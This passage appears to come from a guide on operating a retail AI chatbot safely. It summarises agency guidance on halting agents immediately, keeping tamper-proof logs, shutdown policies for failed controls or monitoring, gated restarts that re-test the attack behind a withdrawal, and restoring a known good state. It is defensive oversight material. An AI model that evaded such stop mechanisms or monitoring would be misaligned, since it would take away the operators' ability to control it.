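Security agencies also expect companies to be able to stop an agent quickly. The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 calls for the ability to halt agents immediately and for tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The US practices issued in October recommend shutdown policies that cover unintended actions, failed controls and failed monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

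Restarting should be harder than stopping. One employee on duty can switch off refunds, but only the manager who accepted the risk should be able to switch them back on. The Vanguard USA describes recommended practices that include checking before a restart that the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work. The retailer should also repeat the attack that caused the withdrawal and try new variations of it.

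ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For a chatbot, this means keeping the earlier system prompt, tools, filters and help pages, along with the model version the team tested them with. The retailer may be unable to restore that state if its provider has withdrawn the model. It can then show the same page of links it uses when the budget runs out, which works without a model.
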